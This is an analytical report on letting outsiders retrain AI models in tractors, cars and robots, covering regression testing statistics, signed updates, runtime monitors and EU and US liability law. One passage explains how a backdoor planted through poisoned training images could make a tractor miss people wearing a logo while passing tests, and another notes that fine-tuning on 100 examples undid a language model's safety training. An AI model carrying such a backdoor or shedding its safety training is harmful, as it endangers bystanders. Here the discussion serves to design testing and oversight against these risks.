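When nobody takes over support, the manufacturer's last update should leave the product as safe as possible without it. For a car, that would mean installing outstanding fixes, then closing the wireless route for commands while still letting a workshop connect by cable. The fixes should come first because a car that misses the final update can no longer receive it over the air. Fisker's figures suggest that all but 196 of the 7,745 recalled cars had been dealt with by the end of March 2025, just before the servers went down.

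It would usually be a mistake to switch off emergency braking just because support has ended. Insurance claims suggest that these systems continue to prevent crashes in older cars, so disabling one would probably cause more harm than it prevented. A known fault that makes the car brake at random would be a better reason. Steering assistance is easier to give up, because the driver can steer without it, and a warehouse robot can park itself and wait.

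An implant may have no safe state of this kind. If Second Sight had switched off every Argus II when it stopped support, the risk from faulty signals would have ended, but users would have lost the vision the device gave them. A responsible maker would arrange spare parts, medical information and a successor before the first patient receives an implant.

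## How an outsider's change could be tested, signed and monitored

A custodian that holds the signing key for an abandoned machine has to decide whose changes to sign. A maker or regulator would face the same decision if it let outsiders retrain machines that are still supported. For example, an independent developer might offer to retrain the model in the autonomous tractor that stops 20 times a day for dust clouds, so that it drives through dust but still stops for people. Someone would then have to verify that the retrained model does both.

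### From request to release

The developer first records fingerprints of the model's weights and of the code around them, the confidence level at which the tractor brakes, and the part numbers of its cameras. Two tractors of the same make and year may differ in any of these, and a test on one combination is weak evidence about another.

The developer then states what may change, much as a medical device maker does in a predetermined change control plan. The tractor may stop less often for dust, but it must not miss more people, animals or vehicles than before or brake later for them. It must still stop when mud covers a camera. The developer needs the maker's list of safety behaviours to complete this statement.

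| Step | What the outsider needs from the maker | What can stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the version | Version numbers and fingerprints | The contents of the files |
| State what may change | Descriptions of the model's inputs and outputs, and a list of safety behaviours | Source code |
| Retrain | The weights, or a way to train them on the maker's computers | The original training data, if the developer can collect enough |
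| Run regression tests | Practice scenes, pass marks and the old model's outputs | The scenes in the final test |
| Get approval | Answers to the approver's questions about other components | Weights and data, from everyone except the approver |
| Sign | A machine that accepts the approver's signature | Every private signing key |
| Install | A loading tool and instructions | The tool's source code |
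| Monitor | Logs of stops, overrides and faults | The identities of other owners |
| Roll back | The last approved version, in a form the machine accepts | The contents of the files |

Makers will probably resist handing over the weights more than anything else, because a competitor could copy them. The maker or a custodian could instead run the training on its own computers with the developer's images, and return only test results and a signed file. This arrangement would need a deadline, or the maker could block a rival's change by doing nothing.

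The approver needs access to the model's weights because testing alone can miss a backdoor. Chen and Das describe backdoors, which an attacker creates by adding a small pattern to some training images and changing their labels. The trained model behaves normally until the pattern appears. A tractor with a backdoor might fail to detect anyone wearing a particular logo, yet pass every test that doesn't include the logo. A developer could introduce a backdoor unknowingly by training on images from the internet. Inspecting the weights gives the approver a better chance of finding it but doesn't guarantee that they will. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) points out that checking claims about an AI system without direct access to it is still an open problem.

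### What a clean test proves

A regression test runs the old and new versions on the same scenes and looks for negative flips. It also shows how often the new version fails overall. Suppose it never fails in n scenes. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

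The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the model fails once, showing the same bound takes about 47,000 trials, and if it fails twice, about 63,000.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent. If a developer films 300 people crossing a field and takes 100 frames from each film, the 30,000 frames count as little more than 300 trials, because a model that misses someone in one frame will probably miss them in the next. With 300 trials, the bound is no tighter than 1%.

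The trials must also include the hazards that matter. If one encounter in 100,000 involves a person lying in the crop, there is a 74% chance that 30,000 random encounters include no such person, so a model that never detects people lying down could easily pass. A targeted test of 300 different scenes, each with someone lying down, would reveal the failure. If a better model passed all 300, it would miss fewer than 1% of such people, or fewer than one encounter in 10 million. Testing ten hazards this way would take 3,000 scenes, a tenth of the number of random encounters.

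A pass is weaker evidence when a developer has made repeated attempts. A model that misses 1% of people lying down has a 4.9% chance of passing 300 scenes by luck. If a developer submits 20 versions that are equally bad but fail on different scenes, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. The approver should count the attempts and use new scenes after each failure.

### Keeping the final test secret

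The approver should keep the final test scenes secret, like a custodian's test cases, so that nobody can train a model to pass them. The approver can still publish the list of hazards and some practice scenes. Chen and Das also propose that an inspector generate new cases during the test to search for failures. For the tractor, the inspector could thicken the simulated dust around a person until the model fails to detect the person.

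Keeping the test scenes secret makes it harder to tell the developer what went wrong. Marino and Lane argue that an automated inspector must report enough detail for a repair to begin, so a single score isn't enough. But an approver who hands over the scenes the system failed cannot use them again. The approver could instead name the hazard and the conditions, such as a person lying in thick dust under a low sun, and release a few scenes and then replace them.

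The maker probably has the best test scenes, and may be tempted to set a harder test for outsiders than for itself. Requiring the maker's own updates to pass the same test would discourage this. It might also catch some of the faults that makers now fix through recalls.

### UN Regulations 155 and 156

Many countries outside the United States regulate vehicle software under UN Regulation 155, which covers protection against cyberattack, and UN Regulation 156, which covers updates. Regulation 156 applies to agricultural vehicles as well as cars, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guide from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority.

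UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires the maker to document each update's purpose, the systems it may affect, any effect on the vehicle's approval, and confirmation that the software has passed verification and validation. The maker must also identify which other systems depend on the updated one and check that the update suits the vehicles that will receive it (UN, 2021). These duties resemble the early steps of the tractor developer's process.

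Vehicles can carry a software identification number for each approval, which an inspector can read through the diagnostic socket. The maker has to protect that number against unauthorised changes. If an outsider loaded new weights without changing the number, the vehicle would still appear to have its approved software. To detect the change, an inspector would also have to check the fingerprint of the weights.

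Under Regulation 156, a government authority audits the maker's update process, tests a sample vehicle and grants a certificate for up to three years. The maker then assesses whether each update affects an approved system. Only the maker or its accredited representative can apply for approval, so an outsider would need the maker's consent to act as that representative. The Vehicle Certification Agency likewise says that only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under Regulation 155.

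UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) leaves a little more room for outsiders because it does not override laws on access to vehicles or on replacement parts, including digital parts. It also requires makers to secure any dedicated environment they provide for aftermarket software. Makers don't have to provide one, and those that do are more likely to open it to a parking app than to a braking model.

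A UN working group is drafting a separate Regulation 155 approval for add-on electronic units. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* explains that the vehicle would first need its own approval, but a different authority could approve the unit. Installers would follow the vehicle maker's instructions without necessarily needing a separate agreement. In May 2026 the group was still discussing how far such approvals should extend to Regulation 156, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It plans to submit a working document in January 2027. The proposal would suit a separate computer, such as the one that runs openpilot, better than new weights for the vehicle's own computer. The approval would cover the unit's cybersecurity, not how well the unit drives.

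### How Uptane divides control

Uptane, an open standard for delivering vehicle software securely, divides control between two stores of signed information. The Image repository holds the software available for all vehicles, signed with keys that stay offline. The Director repository specifies which software each vehicle should install, and its keys are online because it has to respond to vehicles automatically.

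A computer that runs Uptane's full check installs a file only if both repositories have signed for it, so a thief who stole only the Director's key could not make it run malicious software. Less powerful computers may check only the Director's signature, which is too little protection for a braking model. The Director also checks each vehicle's signed list of installed software for conflicts, so it could withhold a new model from a tractor with incompatible camera firmware.

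By default, only the maker controls updates. Uptane's guidance describes several ways to share that control:

- The maker can let a supplier sign its own software, and could presumably do the same for an independent developer. It can also withdraw the permission.
- A third party can propose a different set of updates, which the maker accepts or answers with another proposal.
- A fleet owner can run its own Director. It can then refuse a maker's update, but on computers that make the full check it cannot install anything the maker has not signed.
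- The maker can let a third party replace the vehicle's basic trusted keys. The third party's repositories then take over from the maker's.

None of these is quite an independent approver, who could allow a tested change over the maker's objection but could not change the rest of the vehicle's software. Uptane seems able to support one. Each vehicle has a file that specifies which repository supplies which software, and that file could have the tractor get the model's weights from the approver's repository and everything else from the maker's. The maker would have to set this up, and is unlikely to do so unless a law or a large customer demands it.

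Uptane's guidance does not yet cover aftermarket computers, although it notes that garages regularly install them. The standard also does not test how software behaves, so it would deliver a dangerous model as securely as a safe one.

### Watching the new model and reversing the change

Before the new model controls the tractor, it can run in shadow mode, where it receives the same images as the old model but its outputs are only logged. The two would disagree about 20 times a day, when the old model stopped for dust and the new one would have kept driving. After 15 days, the developer would have about 300 of these stops to review on video.

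Even if none of the 300 stops involved a person, up to 1% of such stops still could, by the 3/n rule. At 20 stops a day, that would mean driving at somebody every five days. Lowering the bound to one person a year would take about 22,000 stops, none involving a person. One tractor working every day would need three years to record that many, while 100 tractors would need 11 days. An outsider with a single customer therefore needs logs from other farms, which usually only the maker can collect.

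Someone also has to decide in advance which events would require reversing the change, such as failing to detect a single person. Regulation 156 requires vehicles with wireless updates to restore the old version or enter a safe state if an update fails or is interrupted. This requirement does not cover a model that installs correctly but then fails to detect people, so the vehicle will not reverse the change by itself.

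Security measures can also make it harder to restore an earlier version. Uptane recommends release counters, which block older versions, and advises makers to remove obsolete files. An approver would need to keep the last good version and be able to reissue it under a higher number.

### A simple controller in reserve

Because no test can rule out every failure, the tractor should also have a runtime monitor. Lui Sha and other computer scientists developed one such arrangement, called Simplex, in the 1990s. A complex controller normally runs the machine, with a simple, verified controller as a backup. A switching rule transfers control to the backup while the backup can still keep the machine safe.

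Suppose the tractor has a radar that works through dust and a simple controller that can only brake. At 3 metres per second, with half a second to react and braking at 2 metres per second squared, the tractor needs 3.75 metres to stop (3 × 0.5 + 3² ÷ 4). If the rule runs ten times a second, the tractor may travel another 0.3 metres between radar checks. The simple controller must therefore take over when an obstacle is 4.05 metres ahead, plus a margin for radar error.

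This arrangement suits outside changes because engineers can verify the radar, the rule and the brakes without understanding the model. Their verification remains valid after retraining as long as the tractor's speed, brakes and radar stay within the limits they assumed. The approver should not let a developer who has permission to change the model also change the monitor.

Measured results are encouraging but narrow. In simulation, Pham and Le's guard more than halved the number of steps with a collision, but the screening model that Chen, Gao and colleagues tested missed every threat to property. A monitor catches only the hazards its builders designed it to detect. The tractor's radar might miss a child lying in tall wheat, and it would not detect a ditch. Openpilot's limits have a similar gap because they restrict how sharply a car steers but not where it goes.

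The monitor's benefit also depends on how often it misses the same people as the model. If the model misses one person in 1,000 and the monitor independently misses one in 100, both will miss about one in 100,000. If the monitor misses everyone the model misses, the combined rate stays at one in 1,000. A monitor that used the tractor's cameras might therefore add little protection in dust. Testers should run the monitor on the scenes that the new model gets wrong.

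### Open access, graded access or the maker alone

Under open access, any owner could install any model. This option costs owners the least and lets them fix a machine its manufacturer no longer supports without waiting for approval. The objection is that a bad model could harm people who never agreed to the risk, such as a farm worker standing in a dusty field. A monitor that the owner could not alter would reduce the risk, but only for the hazards it covers.

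Reserving changes for the maker avoids the expense of a separate approver and uses the data, tests and logs the maker already has. Owners face higher prices and longer waits, and may get no fix once support ends. The main objection is that the maker would judge both its own work and its competitors'. The maker can also judge wrongly, as Volvo did with its brake update.

The EU has adopted a version of graded access for cars. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/699* (2026), in force since June 2026, limits the conditions carmakers may set when an independent repairer connects a diagnostic tool. The conditions become stricter as the work changes more of the car. Those in each row of the table apply in addition to those in the rows above.

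| Work | What the carmaker may require |
|---|---|
| Read fault codes | No proof of identity |
| Monitor data automatically | An authenticated tool that has collected its credentials online |
| Calibrate a sensor or test a part | A verified business with liability insurance, and a log of each job |
| Configure a replacement part | A continuous online connection during the work |
| Pair a part, or reprogram a computer with the carmaker's software | A verified employee, a record of the software before the work and a health check afterwards |

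Some calibrations also need the continuous connection. Carmakers may not restrict independents more than they restrict their own dealers. Carmakers can suspend a tool or repairer after serious misuse or a security incident, but must notify the approval authority, which has ten days to review the decision. LKQ Europe's *Europe is moving forward on rightful access* praises the idea because repairers need only the level that suits the job. LKQ distributes car parts, so it gains from easier access, but the point is sound.

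The EU scheme handles security better than repair quality. Under it, a carmaker can establish who did the work and whether they are insured, but cannot demand proof that they know how to calibrate a camera. Aviation repair stations, by contrast, must show that they have suitable staff and equipment. The scheme also has no level for an outsider's patch or retrained model. Even for their own software, carmakers do not have to support updates through independent tools until June 2028.

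A further level could allow retrained models from licensed developers if each model passes an independent test, the approver signs it, and its release is monitored. Testing would be the largest cost. If staging a scene cost $50, a test with 3,000 scenes would cost $150,000. That would be $150 per tractor if spread across 1,000 tractors, but far too much for one farm to pay. Reusing the maker's recorded scenes would reduce the cost, although a tractor with different cameras would need new recordings.

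The objection to graded access is that officials must decide in advance which changes are dangerous. The size of a change is a poor guide to its danger, so access levels should depend on which safety behaviours the change can affect. Licensing could also protect established firms by keeping competitors out. Even so, graded access seems the best of the three approaches for machines that work near people who have not accepted the risk. Open access is easier to defend where a machine works behind a fence, or where the owner only wants to read its data.

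## Who is responsible after a change

An approver's signature can establish that a machine may run a retrained model, but it does not determine who pays if the model injures someone. The developer who retrained the model, the company that made the original or the owner who ordered the work could be responsible. Product safety law determines which of them must test and document the changed machine, and liability law determines which must compensate the victim.

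### Becoming a provider under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most of its duties on the provider, the company that develops an AI system and markets it under its own name. The strictest duties concern high-risk systems, which include safety components of products that already need a third-party assessment. Under the amended *Article 25*, which the European Commission has published online, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider if it remains high-risk. The original company then stops being the provider of that particular system.

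The European Commission's *Article 3* sets two conditions for a substantial modification. First, the original provider did not foresee or plan the change in its conformity assessment, the formal check that a product meets the legal requirements. Second, the change affects compliance with the high-risk requirements, such as accuracy and robustness, or alters the system's intended purpose. If a hospital retrained an X-ray model on its own patients' data, the change would probably meet both conditions unless the provider had planned for local retraining. The hospital would then need a new conformity assessment, much as it would have a manufacturer's duties if it remanufactured a device in the United States.

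It is unclear when routine work makes someone a provider. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, treats retraining on newer but similar data as a doubtful case, because it can change how accurate the system is for different groups of people. In June 2026 the European Commission was still preparing guidelines. CERRE points out that a maker can choose how broad its first assessment is, which determines how much others can change later without becoming providers.

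Under EU guidance on product rules, someone who modifies a product does not have to repeat tests on anything the change has not affected. This helps someone who replaces a motor more than someone who retrains a model, because a model's behaviours share the same weights, which makes it hard to know which ones retraining has left unchanged.

A change can also be harmless by itself and still affect another system. In one of CERRE's examples, a model scores patients' risk before surgery, and a second model uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. If patients above 0.3 get the more sensitive alarm, an update that the maker had planned for could lower one patient's score from 0.32 to 0.28 and make the ward model slower to warn about that patient. Neither model has undergone a substantial modification, so nobody has become a new provider.

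In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and gave modifiers a stronger position. The original provider must now give a new provider the necessary technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. A provider that refuses can be fined. This is more than most repair laws require, but the duty does not expressly cover weights or training data and remains subject to trade secret protection. Read literally, it also begins only after somebody has modified the system, although a developer needs to know about failure modes before retraining.

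The amendments also postponed the rules until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as safety components in water supply, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Except for some used by public authorities, systems already on the market by then stay outside the rules until someone significantly changes their design. Retraining an old X-ray model in 2029 could therefore bring it under the rules. Separate EU law on medical devices already makes outsiders take on a manufacturer's duties if they change a device in a way that may affect its compliance.

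Article 25 does not apply to cars, tractors, trains or aircraft. The Act leaves these to their own sector laws, which are supposed to take its requirements into account. The 2026 amendments moved machinery, including factory robots, into the same group.

### Retraining machinery and general-purpose models

The equivalent rule for robots is in the Machinery Regulation, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which applies from 20 January 2027. A physical or digital change is a substantial modification if it meets three conditions:

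- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- Dealing with that risk requires protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong.

Whoever makes such a change takes on a manufacturer's duties for the affected machine. Non-professionals who modify a machine for their own use are exempt.

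The warehouse that retrained its robots on fast night-time driving would probably meet this test, because the remedy is a lower speed limit in the safety controller. The test works less well when no protective device would help. If retraining made a robot more likely to mix two dangerous cleaning products, the remedy might be better training data, and the change could fall outside the definition even though it increased the risk.

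By August 2028 the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, but it does not have to carry over Article 25 of the AI Act. A warehouse could therefore take on a manufacturer's duties without the right to documents and technical access that a hospital will have.

A different guideline covers general-purpose models, such as large language models. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, explains that someone who modifies such a model may become the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

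Few repairers will come near this threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, or piece of text. A model with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore needed about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, a third of which is 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning it once through 100 examples of 500 tokens each takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁵, or one hundred-millionth of the threshold. Yet 100 harmless examples were enough to undo much of a model's safety training in Guo and colleagues' experiment. The guideline may identify companies that have built something close to a new model, but it is no guide to whether a change is safe. (A developer who puts the fine-tuned model to a high-risk use can still become a provider under Article 25.)

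### The new Product Liability Directive

Since 1985, EU law has made manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products, even if they were not careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the old rules for products marketed after 8 December 2026. It counts software as a product, so a company that sells retrained weights may be a manufacturer in its own right. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. A hobbyist's altered copy of openpilot might qualify for this exemption, but the official version is a harder case because comma.ai sells the computer that runs it.

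A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after it sold the product. Under the new Directive, this defence fails if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, provided that cause was within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can still send updates to a car generally has that control. If Volvo's faulty brake update had injured a driver under these rules, the company could not have avoided liability by showing that the car left the factory with working brakes.

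The maker's control also extends to modifications by others that it authorises or consents to. A carmaker that approved an independent developer's braking model could therefore be liable for the model's defects. If it refused, it could argue that the change was outside its control. This gives makers a financial reason to withhold approval even from careful work.

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and then makes it available on the market counts as its manufacturer. A modification is substantial if it meets the threshold in the relevant safety law. If that law has no threshold, the modification must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's risk assessment did not foresee, and must also increase the risk or change the hazard. Restoring a camera to its specified position would not meet this test, so a shop that only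 calibrates should not become a manufacturer.

A modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect relates to a part of the product that the modification did not affect. A workshop that changed a tractor's seat could easily prove this after a brake failure. A developer who retrained a braking model would find it much harder to prove that the retraining did not affect how the model recognises cyclists.

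According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's summary, the Directive may also cover products sold before its start date if they are substantially modified or updated after that date. A contract cannot limit liability to an injured person, so a waiver signed by the car's owner would not protect the shop.

Member states have to write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many look likely to be late. *EU Product Liability Directive* (Reed Smith, 2026), a law firm's count from late summer, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps and five had made no known progress. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reported on 1 December that the new rules would apply in Germany from 9 December, which suggests that Germany has adopted its law. Austria's government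 had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

If a state is late in implementing the Directive, an injured person generally cannot enforce it directly against a private company and has to rely on existing national law. National versions may also differ. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden propose less demanding wording for when a court may presume a defect in a technically complex case.

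The Directive compensates only people, not companies, and does not cover property used exclusively for work, so a farming company whose driverless tractor crashed into its own barn would need another basis for its claim. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to sue over carelessness, but the Commission withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Parliament's centrist parties disagree about whether to bring such rules back.

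### American law and the John Eagle verdict

In the United States, product liability is mainly state law. A maker is generally liable for a defect that existed when it sold the product, and can defend itself by showing that a later modification caused the harm. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a worker injured his hand reaching through a hole that a factory had cut in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine. New York's highest court held that the maker was not liable for a substantial alteration that made a safe product dangerous.

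The defence has limits. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), the same court held that the maker of a meat grinder could still be liable for failing to warn users about the danger of removing its guard. Some states, such as North Carolina, favour makers more. Its statute protects a maker when an alteration caused the injury, unless the alteration followed the maker's instructions or the maker expressly consented to it. As in the EU, this gives makers a reason to withhold consent.

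American courts usually treat repair as a service, so an injured person normally has to prove negligence, meaning that the repairer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. A maker's written procedure is strong evidence of what reasonable care requires, though departing from it is not automatically negligent.

The best-known example is the verdict against John Eagle Collision Center, a Dallas body shop owned by a dealership group. The shop had replaced a Honda Fit's hail-damaged roof and glued on the new panel, although Honda's procedure called for welding. Matthew and Marcia Seebachan later bought the car second-hand without knowing about the repair. In 2013 a pickup truck slid into their path, and the crash left them trapped in the burning car with severe injuries. Their lawyers argued that the glued roof had weakened the body. In 2017 a jury put the damages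 at about $42 million and held the shop 75% responsible, which made its share $31.5 million.

The verdict gives shops a strong reason to follow makers' procedures, including those for calibration. It is a weaker argument for letting only dealers do repairs, since this shop was part of a dealership group. It offers little guidance on retraining, because makers do not publish a procedure for outsiders. In a retraining case, a jury would have to decide what a careful developer should have tested, probably after hearing experts disagree.

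### A braking model and a missed cyclist

Suppose an independent shop retrains a car's emergency braking model because the car keeps braking for shadows under bridges. The shop installs the new weights in 20 customers' cars without the maker's consent. Six months later, one of the cars fails to brake for a cyclist at dusk while the driver is not paying attention, and the cyclist is badly hurt. The maker's servers hold the camera images and the model's outputs from the seconds before the crash.

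The most useful evidence would come from running both versions of the model on those images, with the same camera settings and braking threshold.

| Old model | Retrained model | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Detects the cyclist in time | Misses the cyclist | The retraining caused a negative flip |
| Misses the cyclist | Misses the cyclist | The weakness was there before the shop's work |
| Detects the cyclist in time | Detects the cyclist in time | The fault may lie in the brakes or the code that controls them |

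Timing matters as well as detection. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour (13.9 metres per second) and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 12 metres to stop. If the old model would have started braking 20 metres from a cyclist and the new one started at 9 metres, the car hit the cyclist at about 7 metres per second even though the new model detected them. A log that recorded only whether the model detected the cyclist would not show this failure.

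In an EU country that has adopted the Directive, the cyclist could sue both the shop and the maker. The cyclist could not rely on Article 25 of the AI Act, which does not apply to cars. The cyclist would have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them. The court must consider that emergency braking exists to prevent harm, so a failure to prevent it counts in the cyclist's favour. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or a causal link that the cyclist has shown to be likely. The defendants can then try to rebut the presumption.

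The shop might argue that it never made the car available on the market, since it only returned the car to its owner. The cyclist could answer that the shop supplied software, which is a product, and produced it commercially. Courts have not yet settled this point.

Once the cyclist has made the claim plausible, the court can order the maker, as a defendant, to disclose the logs. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective. The Directive lets the shop seek disclosure from the cyclist but not from the maker, so the shop has to rely on national procedure to get the logs. The EU's Data Act also lets the car's owner obtain much of the data the car generates and share it with the shop, but the maker may argue that this does not cover the model's outputs.

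The shop needs the logs more than anyone because, without them, it may be unable to rebut a presumption against it. If the old model would also have missed the cyclist, the shop can argue that its work made no difference, but it must still persuade the court that the modification did not affect the relevant part of the model. The driver's inattention would not reduce what the cyclist could recover under the Directive, although fault by the cyclist could.

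In an American court, the cyclist would probably sue the driver and the shop for negligence and sue the maker over the design. The make-inoperative rule would probably not apply, since no federal standard yet requires emergency braking. The maker would raise the modification defence, which the first row of the table would support but the second would undermine, because the same crash would have happened without the modification. The cyclist could also argue that the maker knew outsiders were retraining its models and failed to warn them about a known weakness.

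To win against the shop, the cyclist would have to show that a reasonable test would have found the problem. Testing the new model only on bridges would be strong evidence of carelessness. If the shop had run 300 varied cyclist scenes without a failure, the jury might decide that it had taken reasonable care, even though the model later failed. Under the EU's Directive, the same tests would not excuse a manufacturer whose product was defective.

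In the United States, the cyclist and the shop can both demand relevant evidence from the maker, even if nobody has sued it. But a company that does not expect to be involved in a lawsuit may lawfully delete its logs on schedule, so the cyclist's lawyer has to ask the maker soon after the crash to preserve them. Missing logs tend to hurt the cyclist in the United States, because the cyclist must prove negligence. In Europe, they tend to hurt the shop once a court has presumed a defect. The maker can be in a strong position in both places because it holds the evidence and sees it first.

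### Who can pay

In the EU, the car's compulsory insurance would normally compensate the cyclist first. The Directive then allows the insurer to take over the claim and pursue the shop or the maker. American drivers often carry much less cover. Texas requires only $30,000 of cover for each injured person, so a badly hurt cyclist there has more reason to sue the shop directly.

A garage's liability insurance usually covers injuries caused by completed work, but a policy written for brake pads and windscreens may exclude software. Reed Smith advises businesses to check their product, cyber and technology policies for such exclusions. The coverage limit may also be too low. A shop with $1 million of cover would have been $30.5 million short after the John Eagle verdict, and most small businesses would go bankrupt before paying that. The Directive allows, but does not require, member states to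 set up a separate scheme to compensate victims when the liable company is insolvent.

An insurer also has to set a price without any record of past claims. Suppose a serious crash costs $5 million, and a carelessly retrained model causes one per 5,000 car-years while a carefully retrained one causes one per 100,000. The expected cost per car is $1,000 a year with the first model and $50 with the second. If the insurer can't tell which is which and expects equal numbers of each, it has to charge at least $525 per car. The careful shop then pays more than ten times the cost of its own risk, while the careless one pays about half.

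### Careless work or all outside work?

For ordinary repairs, these rules mainly deter careless work. A shop that calibrates a camera can follow the maker's procedure, keep the results and use them to defend itself. It can also buy insurance priced from a long history of similar jobs. In the John Eagle case, the shop was held liable for departing from a published method, and other shops could avoid the same liability by following that method.

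The rules probably deter most outside retraining. Suppose a proper test costs $150,000, as in the tractor example, and insurers lower the yearly premium per car from $1,000 to $50 for a model that passes. A developer with 1,000 cars would save $950,000 a year and recover the cost of the test in about two months. The shop with 20 cars would save $19,000 a year and need almost eight years. It could reasonably refuse the job, but a reckless shop with few assets might retrain the model without testing or insurance, since it has little to lose in court.

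Some deterrence is desirable, because the cyclist never agreed to the shop's experiment. Lowering the standard of care for small shops would leave victims to bear the losses. It would be better to make it cheaper for shops to prove they worked carefully. The law could require makers to preserve the images and outputs from every serious crash and give them to all parties on the same terms. It could also let a maker cooperate with an independent test without treating that cooperation as consent to the new model, so that a maker who helps a careful developer would not become liable for the developer's mistakes.
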